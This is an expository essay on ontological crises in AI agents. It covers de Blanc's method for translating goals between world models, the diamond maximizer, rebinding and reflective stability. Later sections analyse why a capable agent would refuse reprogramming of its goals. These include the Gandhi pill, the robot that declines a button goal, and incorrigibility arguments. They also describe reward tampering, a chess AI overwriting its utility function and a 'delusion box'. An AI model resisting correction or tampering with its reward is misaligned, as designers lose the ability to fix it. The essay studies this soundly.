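# Does AI safety require agents to stay coherent through ontological shifts?

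## What it means to stay coherent when a world model changes

An agent goes through an ontological crisis when its picture of the world changes so much that its goal stops making sense. AI safety researchers study these crises because a system that learns may revise its picture of the world many times, and its designers want to know what happens to the goal they gave it. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on decision theory and AI, gave the example of a household robot whose job is to find loose change. Its designers gave it a model of the world that treats everyday objects as basic and includes some high-school physics and a crude psychology for people and pets. They wrote its goal in the same terms. Then a prankster upgrades the model to modern particle physics. The part of the program that scores outcomes takes a list of objects with shapes and colors as input. When it receives particles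 instead, it throws an error and the robot crashes.

The robot's new model is more accurate than its old one, but adopting it has left the robot unable to do its job.

In this literature, an agent is any person or thing that acts to achieve a goal. The robot's world model is whatever it uses to predict the results of its actions, and its ontology is the kinds of things and states that model contains: coins, floors and cats before the prank, particles afterwards. Its utility function gives each possible outcome a number for how much the robot wants it, so a world with more coins in the jar scores higher. The prank is an ontological shift because it changes the kinds of things in the model. It is also an ontological crisis because the robot's goal is no longer well defined in the new model. Not every shift is a crisis. If the prankster had left the old list of objects in place next to the particles,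 the robot's goal would still have been well defined even though its ontology had changed.

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes a hypothetical agent that must keep a region of space at a certain temperature and understands temperature as the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts quantum physics, its best model may contain no atoms. The paper also proposes a mathematical method for carrying a goal from the old model to the new one.

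### Four properties that come apart

An agent can "stay coherent" through such a change in at least four senses. Its goal may remain defined, so that its utility function still assigns a number to the outcomes it can now conceive of. Its preferences may be consistent with each other at a given time, which is the strict sense of coherence. Its goal may be preserved, so that it still aims at the same things in the world. Or the agent may endorse its goal, meaning it would keep the goal if it could rewrite itself. An agent can have any one of these properties and lack another, and much of the argument about ontological crises switches between these meanings.

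The crashed robot's goal is undefined, but its preferences are not inconsistent, because it has no preferences about particles that could conflict with each other. Decision theorists distinguish these two faults. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) calls preferences complete if, for any two options, the agent ranks one at least as high as the other. They are transitive if, whenever the agent ranks B at least as high as A and C at least as high as B, it also ranks C at least as high as A. For a finite set of options, a utility function can represent the agent's preferences exactly when both conditions hold. A gap violates completeness and a cycle violates transitivity, so either one rules out a utility function. But many philosophers think a gap isn't irrational as long as the agent could fill it without creating a cycle.

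A goal can even start out undefined. Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) deals with an agent whose designers must describe its goal before it has learned its model of the world. If the description matches nothing in the learned model, the agent either fails or keeps searching for a match.

The converse fault is to have preferences that are complete but inconsistent. Suppose a buyer compares cars A and B by speed and prefers B, compares B and C by safety and prefers C, then compares A and C by looks and prefers A. The buyer has a preference between every pair of cars, but those preferences form a cycle. An agent in the middle of an ontological shift could conceivably end up with such a cycle if it scored some pairs of outcomes with its old concepts and other pairs with its new ones.

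Coherence in this sense applies to an agent's preferences at a single moment. An agent that wants coins on Monday and buttons on Tuesday has changed its goal, but it may have been coherent on both days. Coherence alone therefore gives little assurance of safety. Suppose an engineer repairs the robot in a hurry and tells it that a coin is any lump of matter containing copper. The robot can now rank every outcome without gaps or cycles, but it starts pulling the wiring out of the walls because copper wire counts as a coin.

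*Ontology identification*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, an online forum where much of this discussion has taken place, works through a stranger version in which the task is to build an agent that makes as much diamond as possible. Diamond seems easy to define as carbon atoms, each covalently bound to four other carbon atoms. Suppose the designers know about atoms but not nuclei, and build an agent with unlimited computing power, AIXI-atomic, whose every hypothesis about the world is a simulation of classical atoms. The agent can then count the diamond in any world it considers. But our universe is not made of classical atoms, so none of its hypotheses describes that universe directly. The simplest hypothesis that fits the experimental data is that an enormous computer, itself built of classical atoms, simulates quantum physics and sends the results to the agent's webcam. AIXI-atomic will therefore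 try to maximize diamond in the imagined universe around that computer. It is hard to say what it would do in practice, but it would have no reason to make the diamonds its designers had in mind, because they don't fit its definition of diamond.

AIXI-atomic is the clearest case of an agent that stays consistent without preserving its goal. Its utility function always returns a number. The trouble is that it cannot leave the ontology it began with, so strictly speaking it never undergoes an ontological shift. A common-sense agent would conclude that a carbon atom is "really" a nucleus with six protons and its electrons, and go on making diamonds. Reattaching a goal to the right things in a new model is called rebinding. The right things are clear in central cases, but borderline cases can require choices that the original definition does not settle. For example, once the agent knows about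 neutrons, it has to decide whether carbon-14, which has two more of them than ordinary carbon, counts as carbon.

Humans provide better examples of a goal that survives confusion. *Holding on to Reasons of the Heart*, by Franklin-Hall and Jaworska, discusses Doris, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whose daughter Debbie made a documentary about her. Doris no longer knows that Debbie is her daughter. She wonders whether they went to elementary school together or were sorority sisters, and she is taken aback when Debbie tells her the truth. Yet she still cares whether Debbie is happy and still wants her company and affection. Her concern is still directed at Debbie, even though she no longer has the right description of her.

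Franklin-Hall and Jaworska think that emotional traces can still do this after a person has forgotten the facts, citing an experiment by Daniel Tranel and Antonio Damasio. The patient in the experiment could not retain anything new for longer than about forty seconds. For five days, one staff member was friendly to him, another was unpleasant and a third was businesslike. He showed no sign of recognizing any of them afterwards. But when the researchers showed him photographs that paired each staff member with a stranger, and asked whom he would go to for a treat, he picked the friendly one 88% of the time, the businesslike one 56% and the unpleasant one 22%.

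Doris is an imperfect example. Her confusion is mostly in what she believes about Debbie, and nobody checked whether her preferences were cyclic. But she moves between wishes suited to an old classmate and wishes suited to a daughter, and the two are hard to reconcile. Philosophers also dispute whether the attitude that survives is the original one. Niko Kolodny holds that loving someone includes believing that the relationship makes one's concern appropriate, so on his account a person who could no longer form that belief would have something simpler than love. Even then the concern would have the same object, which is all that preservation means here.

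### Endorsing a goal

The remaining property is called reflective stability. A property of an agent is reflectively stable if an agent able to modify itself would choose to keep it. The stock example in LessWrong's *Reflective stability* is a paperclip maximizer, an agent that values nothing but paperclips. It will build only successors with the same goal, because any others would make fewer paperclips. Its goal is therefore reflectively stable, though of no use to anyone. Yudkowsky points out in *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom* that a great many different utility functions would be stable in the same way, so an agent's approval of its own goal is no evidence that the goal is the one its designers intended.

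Orderly agents can also fail the test. A satisficer accepts any option whose expected result is good enough. It would approve of building another satisficer, but it may also approve of building a maximizer, an agent that always takes the best option it can find, because that result would be good enough too. An agent may also lose a goal it endorses. LessWrong's *Preference stability* describes less advanced agents that would improve themselves in a way that preserved their goals if they knew how, but cannot tell what outcomes different changes to themselves would lead to.

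A goal can last without this kind of endorsement. Hirsch (2023), in *Why we have duties of autonomy towards marginal agents*, adapts the case of Martha, who has had Alzheimer's for five years and can no longer name the month or the year. She regularly takes part in research on the disease, seems content afterwards, and becomes aggressive when someone refuses to let her join in. Hirsch argues that this sort of caring need not rest on reflection about one's own desires. Martha insists on taking part, but she may have no view on whether to keep wanting to.

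### The end of a shift and the time in between

An agent can also have these properties at some times and not at others. Suppose the owner finds the robot no longer running, works out which arrangements of particles are coins, rewrites the scoring rule accordingly and switches the robot back on. The robot's goal was undefined for an hour, but now it collects coins again.

This is endpoint preservation: after the shift is over, the goal again picks out what it was meant to pick out. The continuity assumption is the claim that safety needs more, namely that the goal stay defined, consistent and unchanged at every moment of the shift. If a shift starts at time $t_0$ and ends at $t_1$, endpoint preservation is a condition on $t_1$, and the continuity assumption adds a condition on every moment from $t_0$ onwards. "Unchanged" has to refer to what the goal aims at. Its wording must change with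 the model, or the agent ends up like AIXI-atomic. (Continuity over time has nothing to do with the "continuity axiom" of utility theory, which says that if you rank B between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to you as B.)

Writers do not always make clear whether an agent must stay coherent at every step of a change in its world model or only before and after it. LessWrong, for example, describes the goal of this research as an agent that optimizes the same external facts "even as" it modifies its representation of the world, which could mean either.

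If an agent's goal is right again after an ontological shift, does safety also require that the goal was defined, consistent and unchanged throughout the shift?

One reason to answer yes is that the agent might do lasting damage during the gap. The robot lay on the carpet, but a different machine with a broken goal might have kept moving. Another worry is that a gap makes a good ending less likely, because a goal that has lost its connection to the world model may never regain it, or may be connected to the wrong thing. Strictly, this second worry falls outside the question, which assumes a good ending, but it matters a great deal in practice because a good ending isn't guaranteed. Assessing it requires evidence about whether breaks in a goal tend to become permanent, rather than about how much harm an agent can do in an hour. Value drift, a gradual change in what an agent aims at, whether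 or not the agent chose it, is a separate danger because it can happen without a change of ontology.

Writers tend to lean toward one of roughly two views. On the continuity view, a safe agent must hold its goal without interruption and be built so that it would keep that goal through its own changes. *Why Reflective Stability is Important* gives a reason with a programming example. The designers of an AI have proved that one of its internal searches can never turn up a malicious program, but the proof assumes that the search runs for exactly 100 steps. More steps would give better results, so if the AI can edit its own code, it may well raise the number, and the proof would no longer apply.

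On the endpoint view, an agent may go through a period of contained incoherence as long as its goal comes out right. During this limited period, the goal is undefined or inconsistent, but the agent can do little lasting harm. People who take this view usually rely on someone being able to step in, and so on corrigibility, the agent's willingness to let its designers correct it, change its goals or shut it down. *Evaluating stability of unreflective alignment* leans this way. It observes that most alignment work does not aim at stability under reflection on values and calls this probably the most sensible approach, but warns of a threat that could undermine all such work. It is not specifically about ontological shifts, so it shows sympathy for the endpoint view more than it settles the question. LessWrong's wiki entry on ontological crises leaves room for both the endpoint view and the view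 that agents must stay coherent throughout. It says the designers may detect a change in the AI's preferences and safely fix it, or they may not notice until something goes wrong.

Any real AI would also be an embedded agent, part of the world it models, smaller than that world and made of parts that can change. This makes guarantees of either sort harder to obtain. Both camps assume that a goal written in one set of concepts can be carried over into another at all.

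## How a goal is translated into a new world model

De Blanc's 2011 method for carrying a goal into a new model is simple enough to check by hand. He tried it on only one example, a corridor, but the example is precise enough to show what translation does to a goal and where it fills in details the goal left unspecified.

Designers could avoid translation by writing the goal in terms of what the agent senses, since an agent's picture of the world can change while its sensors stay the same. The theoretical agent AIXI, for example, tries to maximize the rewards it receives through an input channel, whatever it believes about the world outside, so its goal never becomes undefined. De Blanc rejects this approach because designers care about changes in the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy that the agent may learn to manipulate. Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* describes an extreme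 case from Ring and Orseau, a "delusion box" that lets an agent rewrite its own observations. They argued that a reward-seeking agent would choose to use the box once it was sure enough that the box existed. Hibbard contrasts this with his concern for his dogs, which are out of sight and, he believes, resting in the kitchen. He wants them to be happy, which is different from wanting to see happy dogs.

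A goal about the dogs themselves has to be stated in terms of some model that contains dogs, and that model may change.

### Matching two models by what they predict

De Blanc works with finite state models, in which the world is always in one of $n$ states that the agent never observes directly. At each time step the agent takes an action, the world moves to a new state that depends on the action and the previous state, and the agent receives a sensation that depends on the new state. Both the new state and the sensation can depend partly on chance.

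Each action $x$ has an $n \times n$ transition matrix $T^x$, where $n$ is the number of states. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the probability that action $x$ takes the world from state $j$ to state $i$, so every column adds up to one. An output matrix $A$ has a row for each sensation and a column for each state, and each entry is the probability of having that sensation in that state.

When an agent replaces its old world model $O_0$ with a new one, $O_1$, its utility function $U$ still assigns numbers only to states of $O_0$. To score a state of $O_1$, the agent can find the corresponding state of $O_0$ and use that state's score. This requires a map $\phi$ from new states to old ones. The new utility function is then $U\circ\phi$, which applies $\phi$ first and then $U$.

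A new state may not correspond neatly to a single old one, so $\phi$ is stochastic: it gives each new state a probability distribution over old states. Written as a matrix, it has a row for each old state and a column for each new state. The utility of a new state $s$ is then the average of the old utilities, weighted by those probabilities:

$$(U\circ\phi)(s)=\sum_r \phi_{rs}\,U(r)$$

This formula has two consequences that de Blanc doesn't spell out. Because each column of $\phi$ adds up to one, every new state has to be treated as a mixture of old ones, even if it is unlike anything the agent knew before. The new state's utility is then an average of old utilities, so the agent can never rate a new state above the best state in its old model or below the worst.

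De Blanc has three requirements for $\phi$:

1. It should depend only on the structure of the two models, so it makes no difference how anyone has labeled the states.
2. If the models are isomorphic, meaning that they are the same model with the states renamed, $\phi$ should be the renaming.
3. If they are nearly isomorphic, $\phi$ should be nearly a renaming.

The second may look pointless, since an agent has no reason to swap a model for an identical one. The third matters most. Both models describe the same reality, so they should resemble each other if they are any good.

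De Blanc measures how close the translation is to a renaming with an idea based on bisimulation, a concept from computer science in which each of two systems can simulate the other. Suppose the agent is in some state of the new model and wants to predict what will happen if it moves right. It can calculate this directly with $T_1^R$, or it can translate its state into the old model with $\phi$, predict the move there with $T_0^R$, and translate the result back with a second map. De Blanc calls this second map $\phi^{-1}$, although it need not be a true inverse. If the translation is good, $\phi^{-1}T_0^x\phi$ will be close to $T_1^x$ for every action $x$, and $\phi T_1^x\phi^{-1}$ will be close to $T_0^x$. The models should also give similar predictions of what the agent will sense, so $A_0\phi$ should be close to $A_1$, and $A_1\phi^{-1}$ should be close to $A_0$.

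"Close" here refers to the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly one probability distribution $q$ stands in for another, $p$:

$$D(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_i p_i\log\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

It is zero when the two are identical, and infinite if $q$ rules out something that $p$ allows. To compare two matrices, de Blanc calculates the divergence for each pair of columns and adds up the results. He treats each model's own matrices as the truth $p$ and the translated ones as the approximation $q$. The best pair of maps is the one that minimizes the total:

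$$\sum_x D(T_1^x\|\phi^{-1}T_0^x\phi)+D(A_1\|A_0\phi)+\sum_x D(T_0^x\|\phi T_1^x\phi^{-1})+D(A_0\|A_1\phi^{-1})$$

(The formula printed in the paper has an extra map in each of the two sensory terms, which leaves the matrices with the wrong sizes to multiply. The version above follows de Blanc's explanation in words.)

This total does not include the utility function. The method chooses $\phi$ only by how well the two models predict each other, so an agent that wants to reach the right end of a corridor would get the same $\phi$ as one that wants to avoid it.

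### The corridor with a fifth square

The agent in de Blanc's example believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right, and if it tries to walk past either end it stays where it is. It can sense whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so $U=(0,0,0,1)$. Then it discovers that the corridor has five squares.

De Blanc thinks the most plausible answer is that the agent should stand at the right end of the corridor. He adds that one could argue, with some stretching, for the square next to it, because the corridor is longer than the agent expected.

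He searched for the two maps by hill-climbing, which starts from random numbers and keeps making small changes that improve the total until none does. Such a search can get stuck at a solution that is only better than its neighbors, and his program found several of these. The best result from ten runs was a pair of maps, with the squares numbered from the left. This is $\phi$:

| | New 1 | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 | New 5 |
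|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

And this is $\phi^{-1}$:

| | Old 1 | Old 2 | Old 3 | Old 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New 1 | 1 | 0.014 | 0.001 | 0 |
| New 2 | 0 | 0.715 | 0 | 0 |
| New 3 | 0 | 0.270 | 0.283 | 0 |
| New 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.715 | 0 |
| New 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each column of $\phi$ translates one of the five new squares. The two leftmost squares correspond to the two leftmost squares of the old corridor, and likewise for the two rightmost. The middle square has no counterpart, so $\phi$ divides it almost evenly between the old second and third squares.

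Since $U$ is 1 for the last old square and 0 for the others, $U\circ\phi$ is the bottom row of $\phi$, which is $(0,0,0,0,1)$. The agent should therefore stand at the right end of the longer corridor. Only one square has nonzero utility because the agent can sense the ends directly, and any map that confused an end with another square would predict the wrong sensations.

The fit is much worse in the middle of the new corridor than at the ends. De Blanc notes that translating from one model to the other and back nearly recovers the original information. This is true at the ends, but a round trip from the middle returns there with a probability of only 0.276, and is more likely to finish one square to the left (0.360) or one to the right (0.355). Predictions also become less accurate. An agent that moves right from the middle is certain to reach the fourth square, but if you make the prediction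 through the old model, the matrices above give that square a probability of only 0.36, and the right end 0.50.

Now give the agent a different goal, to stand on the third square from the left. De Blanc doesn't discuss this goal, but anyone can read off the answer from his matrix. $U$ is now $(0,0,1,0)$, so $U\circ\phi$ is the third row of $\phi$:

$$(0,\;0,\;0.496,\;1,\;0)$$

The translated goal gives full value to the fourth square of the new corridor and about half to the middle square. In the old corridor, the third square was both two steps from the left end and one step from the right end, so nobody had to say which of these mattered. In the new corridor, the middle square is two steps from the left end and the fourth is one step from the right, so the old goal doesn't determine which one the agent should want. The method still mostly favors the fourth square. If the designers had chosen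 the third square in the old corridor because there was a power socket two steps from the left-hand door, the agent would now go to the wrong place.

The half value for the middle square also affects what the agent does. The agent can't stand still except by pushing against an end. In the old corridor, an agent that wanted the third square had to keep stepping off it and back on, and it made no difference whether it stepped left or right. If its utility adds up over time, the translated goal makes the agent move back and forth between the fourth square and the middle, because the middle has a utility of 0.496 and the right end has none. This preference comes entirely from a matrix fitted to predictions, not from the original goal.

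De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says that it works only for a certain class of models and becomes computationally intractable for large ones. He assumes that the agent's sensors and possible actions stay the same, so the method doesn't cover an agent that gets a new camera or arm. He leaves open how to handle time steps of different sizes and models with continuous quantities, and how to find maps efficiently between larger, structured ontologies. He also wonders whether using two rival models is the right approach. Designers could instead write a single model, assign utilities to only some of its states, and have the agent generalize to the rest.

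The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy (2019), in *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, raises a further doubt. Suppose that no experiment could tell state C apart from a coin flip between A and B. By the usual rules for valuing lotteries, C should then be worth exactly the average of A and B. Otherwise the agent's goal would depend on a difference between labels in its model that makes no difference to anything it could ever observe. Kosoy sees no reason to think that de Blanc's translation respects this constraint. (The corridor itself is safe. An agent that walks to the left end and then to the right end, counting its steps, can work out where it started, so no square is equivalent to a lottery over other squares.)

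Kosoy's own approach avoids translation. She attaches rewards to states that she defines by what the agent would sense if it took different actions. Any model that makes such predictions automatically has a reward for each of its states. This differs from rewarding the agent for what it actually sees. She imagines a paperclip maker that works through levers on the outside of a closed box. It can open a shutter to check on its paperclips, but doing so ruins them, so it does best by leaving them unseen most of the time. Kosoy proves that for every reward of this kind, there is an experiment that would estimate it without bias. But the agent can't care about anything that no experiment could measure. Designers who have written their goal in one particular ontology must also convert it into this form, and she leaves the best way of doing that to future research.

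Matching by structure alone works on much larger systems than a corridor, at least when no goal is involved. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) translated between embedding models, neural networks that turn a text into a list of several hundred numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Two such networks usually produce incompatible lists. They trained a translator without ever giving it the same text in both formats. Like de Blanc, they fitted maps in both directions at once and kept the best of several random starts. They also added a penalty for any difference between a list and the result of translating it into the other format and back.

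The translator was first tested on texts like those in its training data, which were search queries and answers from Wikipedia. For most pairs of networks, the closest match to the translated list among 8,192 candidates was the right text more than 90% of the time. For GTR and E5, one of the harder pairs, the figure was 84%. On hospital records, the same GTR-to-E5 translator found the right record only 1% of the time, even though the average similarity between the translated list and the correct one barely changed, from 0.83 to 0.82. Presumably hospital records are so alike that a translated list can be close to the correct one and still be closer to another record's. Two networks whose lists were already similar without translation kept a perfect score. Still, a goal has to pick out particular things, so judging a translated goal by overall fit could be misleading.

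### Making diamonds in an unfamiliar universe

*Diamond maximizer* (Yudkowsky, 2015) poses the problem for a whole universe, where one cannot list every state as one can in the corridor. It asks for a description of a program that would create about as much diamond as physically possible if run on an impossibly large computer. This setup rules out slow hardware as an explanation for failure, and also the complexity of human values, because diamond has a crisp definition. The agent's utility is the total time that carbon atoms spend bonded to exactly four others, over the whole history of the universe. Even this definition originally said three other atoms, as in graphite, until a reader asked whether it should be four.

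Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an article from an online encyclopedia that covered AI alignment, distinguishes two ways the goal could fail to pick out diamond. The designers may not know what diamond is ultimately made of. They could say that carbon has six protons and protons consist of quarks, but quarks may be made of something more basic. Or the designers may know exactly what diamond is and still be unable to find it in the agent's model.

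The second difficulty is severe for an agent like AIXI, whose hypotheses about the world can be any computer programs that predict its sensor readings. We know what such a program's output means because it has to match the webcam's signal, but we have no general way of knowing what anything inside the program means. One program might contain a detailed simulation of atoms in an unfamiliar format. Another might simulate a different universe in which a superintelligent civilization evolves and predicts the webcam's next signal. The designers would then have to find that civilization's concept of diamond, if it had one.

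AIXI-atomic, the agent that can only model universes made of classical atoms, avoids this problem because its designers dictate the format of every hypothesis. Each carbon atom is represented as an object of type 6, followed by a list of the atoms it is bonded to. The agent can therefore measure diamond by counting the type-6 objects with exactly four other type-6 objects on their lists. The drawback is that quantum evidence leads the agent to pursue diamond in an imaginary universe.

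Arbital explains this behavior by noting that an agent that gives zero probability to universes made of quarks will act exactly like one that believes in such universes but scores every outcome in them the same. One can therefore think of AIXI-atomic as caring only about carbon that isn't made of anything smaller. After the quantum experiments, such carbon almost certainly doesn't exist, so AIXI-atomic bases every decision on the tiny remaining chance that it does.

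De Blanc's method can't help this agent, because $\phi$ is a map from a new model and AIXI-atomic never adopts one. Its designers would first have to let it consider other kinds of universe. Then they would face the rebinding problem, for which, according to the article, nobody has even a candidate formula. De Blanc had already published one for finite models, but it would need a list of every possible state of the universe.

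Hibbard proposes matching descriptions instead of mapping states. The designers describe what they want the agent to find, using text, images, sounds or mathematics, and the agent searches its learned model for something that fits. In Arbital's sketch for diamond, the agent looks for things made of three groups of six smaller things, each bound to four others like itself in a tetrahedron. The agent can repeat the search whenever its model changes, without keeping the old model for comparison. But the designers have to guess roughly how a future model will represent carbon. They could also point to diamond indirectly, as whatever causes pictures of diamonds. Any of these searches may turn up several candidates, in which case Arbital suggests that the agent ask its programmers.

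Some people think the diamond example creates the problem it is supposed to illustrate. In a comment on the Arbital article, one reader argues that diamond is so easy to define that people are tempted to write the definition directly into the agent's model, which everyone already agrees is a dead end. A more realistic agent would have learned what a programmer is from experience. When its model of physics changed, it could use the same learning process to work out what a programmer is in the new model, and its beliefs about programmers might even help it understand the new physics. The reader says the philosopher Nick Bostrom independently had the same reaction.

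This seems right about AIXI-atomic, which fails because of a restriction no sensible designer would impose. The same reader concedes that getting agents to care about things in the outside world at all is a real problem. Learned concepts also have borderline cases, just as written definitions do.

### When translation becomes a value judgment

Rebinding a goal about ordinary carbon hardly seems to involve a choice. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* proposes, as a default, that if X turns out to be composed of Y, you should feel about Y as you felt about X. Suppose people valued warmth for its own sake and then learned that heat is the disordered motion of particles. They could despair because nothing is really warm, or they could accept that warm things are made of moving particles and still want them, since the water in the bath is as warm as ever.

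The article presents this rule as a claim about what one ought to do and states that consistency alone doesn't support it. Somebody who is confused about heat can become consistent either by giving up all concern for warmth or by valuing the motion of particles. Neither of the resulting agents would want to become the other. So an agent that demanded only coherence of itself would have no reason to prefer the translation that keeps its goal over the one that discards it.

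Applying the rule also gets harder when the old concept covered more than one thing. People who valued the heat of a fireplace and the heat of a chili pepper as a single good called warmth would learn that the two have little in common physically. They might go on valuing both or change their minds about one. A false theory causes a different problem. Someone might believe that heat is a fluid called caloric and that this fluid is what makes warmth valuable. When they learned that caloric doesn't exist, they could look for the nearest thing to a fluid, perhaps electricity, but it would be more sensible to start again from their original liking for warmth.

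Carbon-14, which has two more neutrons than carbon-12, is a borderline case for the diamond maximizer. *Diamond maximizer* stipulates that a carbon atom may have any number of neutrons. Yudkowsky could include this rule because he knew about neutrons. An agent whose designers had never heard of neutrons would have to infer, from a goal that didn't mention them, whether to count carbon-14.

Arbital compares translating a goal into a new world model to deciding whether a chimpanzee is a person. Once we know that minds are made of parts, we find that chimpanzees have some of the parts people have, such as planning and empathy, but lack others, such as recursive language. We could know every fact about a chimpanzee's brain and still have to decide how much to care about chimpanzees. If we redefine "person" in terms of brain regions, our choice of definition will already have settled that question.

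De Blanc's criterion would have to settle such cases on predictive grounds alone. Carbon-14 behaves so much like ordinary carbon in chemical reactions that a map fitted to chemistry would probably count it in full. That might satisfy a jeweler, but not a customer who wanted a diamond to last forever, because carbon-14 slowly decays into nitrogen.

*Implications of automated ontology identification* considers what it would take for a program to extend human concepts to new cases safely. In the discussion of the article, one of its authors imagines a robot surgeon that could turn a dog into its own mirror image. The dog's organs would work perfectly, but its molecules would be incompatible with those of every other living thing, so it couldn't digest any food on Earth and would starve. If someone did the same to a diamond in a vault, the owner wouldn't mind. The author thinks that a program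 would need to know what we value about dogs to distinguish this fatal change from harmless ones, such as moving or rotating the dog.

Another participant in that discussion answers that the program doesn't need to decide every case. It could label some outcomes "ambiguous", and a planner could then aim for outcomes in which the diamond is clearly safe. This works well for an agent guarding one diamond, since it has plenty of clear ways to succeed. It helps less with an agent told to make as much diamond as possible, which might raise its total by counting ambiguous cases as diamond. An agent that optimizes harder for its goal therefore needs a translation that decides more cases.

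### Goals at the level of tables and chairs

The problems so far come from goals defined in terms of whatever the model treats as basic. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, point out that human values are different. An agent smaller than its world can't track every particle, so it has to use high-level models that contain objects such as tables and chairs. Everything humans value, they suggest, exists only in such models. Because our values aren't defined at the low level, we can keep them when our understanding of that level changes radically. For example, physicists who replaced classical atoms with quantum fields still loved their children. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* similarly takes the inputs to human values to be variables in our own models of the world, not the low-level state of the universe.

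On this view, the agent in de Blanc's other example, which had to control the temperature of a region, got into trouble because its goal was defined in terms of the movement of atoms. If its model had also included temperature as a quantity in its own right, connected to thermometers and melting ice, the agent could have replaced the underlying physics without changing its goal, and so gone through an ontological shift without a crisis.

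This is a strong reason to doubt that new physics must endanger an agent's goals, but it doesn't make translation unnecessary. Demski and Garrabrant say in a footnote that they would also like to be able to say what happens to values when the high-level model shifts radically. They also note that models at different levels don't match perfectly and may contradict each other. Sometimes this is harmless because the high-level model is a known approximation, but sometimes one of the models needs revision, and the agent has to work out which.

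There is also no finished theory of how an agent should reason with several levels of description at once. In Arbital's description, such an agent would think about wings when designing an aircraft, atoms when doing chemistry and nuclei when building a reactor. But according to Arbital, there is no known formal account of probability for these multi-level maps, even with unlimited computing power, and a theory that handled just two levels would be major progress.

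According to the same article, changes in how a model represents diamond should arrive well before any new physics. An agent may find a more efficient way to represent diamonds, and this could break the connection to its goal just as a new particle could. If so, having high-level values protects the agent against the rarer kind of shift, but less against the common kind, in which the agent reorganizes the concepts its goal refers to. Much then depends on whether agents that predict the world well tend to arrive at similar high-level concepts. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives conditions that guarantee a translation between the internal variables of two models that make the same predictions.

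### Before the agent has a translation

Suppose the agent adopts $O_1$ and finds a good $\phi$, and someone who knows what the goal was for settles the borderline cases. The agent's goal is then $U\circ\phi$, which picks out what the designers meant. This is endpoint preservation, the most that a translation of this kind can achieve.

De Blanc's models have time steps for the agent's movements along the corridor, but none for the search that produces $\phi$. He writes that an agent must resolve an ontological crisis before it can make plans to achieve its goals, but he doesn't say what it should do until then. During the search, his method requires only that the agent keep its old model, because the search compares it with the new one.

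De Blanc suggests a way to avoid waiting for the goal to be translated after the agent's model changes. Before switching the agent on, programmers could specify a family of ontologies, write the goal in one of them and have a program translate it into the others. The agent would then have a defined goal in every model it could adopt. However, this only works for ontologies that the programmers can specify in advance, and the most worrying shifts are the ones that nobody foresaw. Kosoy's rewards also never leave the agent without a defined goal, since they apply to any model that predicts what the agent will sense.

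Hibbard accepts that the agent will at first act without its final goal. Until a certain time step, a separate training function motivates it to learn about its environment, and then it switches to the goal its designers want it to pursue. He adds that in many real settings the agent should keep learning after the switch, perhaps by alternating between the two functions. The agent is already acting in the world before the switch, so whether that period is safe depends on the training function and on what the agent can do while it learns.

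## Why a capable agent would protect its own goals

A capable agent would try to control how its goal is translated into a new ontology. It can foresee that a different goal would make it act differently, and it will judge that future by its current goal.

The standard illustration, from Arbital's *Consequentialist preferences are reflectively stable by default*, is a pill that would make Gandhi want to kill people. Gandhi doesn't want anyone to be murdered. If he knows what the pill does, he refuses to take it because he expects that it would lead him to commit murders.

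Gandhi would refuse the pill even though he would be happy with his choice after taking it. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares explain why in *“Intelligent” (Usually) Implies “Incorrigible”*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They retell a joke, already old in 1834, about a man who is glad he doesn't like spinach, because if he liked it he would eat it, and he can't bear the stuff. The man's only objection to spinach is its taste, so a change in his tastes would solve his problem. But if a pill removed Gandhi's horror of killing, the people he killed would still be dead. The argument therefore applies to agents that care about something in the world beyond their own satisfaction.

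### Comparing two goals by the standard of one

Suppose someone offers to reprogram the loose-change robot to collect buttons. Call its present goal $U$ and the button goal $V$. The robot expects to find 300 coins over the next year if it keeps $U$, and 5 coins and 2,000 buttons if it adopts $V$. It will keep $U$ as long as

$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{keep } U] > \mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{adopt } V]$$

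where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the expected value. $U$ appears on both sides. By the standard of $V$ the second future is splendid, but the robot doesn't have $V$ when it decides, so it compares 300 coins with 5 and turns the offer down. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, gives the same treatment to a paperclip maximizer that starts to wonder whether it should preserve ecosystems instead. The question it would ask is which of the two goals leads to more paperclips.

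Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, proved a version of this argument and found where it fails. In their model, each action has two parts: something the agent does in the world, and its choice of the utility function it will have at the next step. What happens then depends on how the agent adds up future utility. Let $h_k$ be everything it has done and observed up to step $k$, and let $\gamma$ be a number between 0 and 1 that gives later steps less weight. At step $t$, a "hedonistic" agent maximizes the expected value of

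$$\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{k-t}\,u_{k+1}(h_k)$$

so it scores each step with the utility function it will have by then. A "realistic" agent maximizes the expected value of

$$\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{k-t}\,u_{t}(h_k)$$

which scores every step with its present utility function, and it correctly predicts how its future self will behave.

Everitt and colleagues give the example of an AI that plays chess by typing its moves and gets a reward for winning. It discovers that, because of a bug, it can type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. A hedonistic agent will type the command. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, its total will be $1+0.9+0.81+\dots=10$, the highest possible, even if it never wins another game. A realistic agent won't use the bug, because a player that values every move equally will win fewer games. They also describe an "ignorant" agent, which uses its present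 utility function but overlooks how changing itself would affect its later actions. It is indifferent to such changes, so it may ruin itself by accident.

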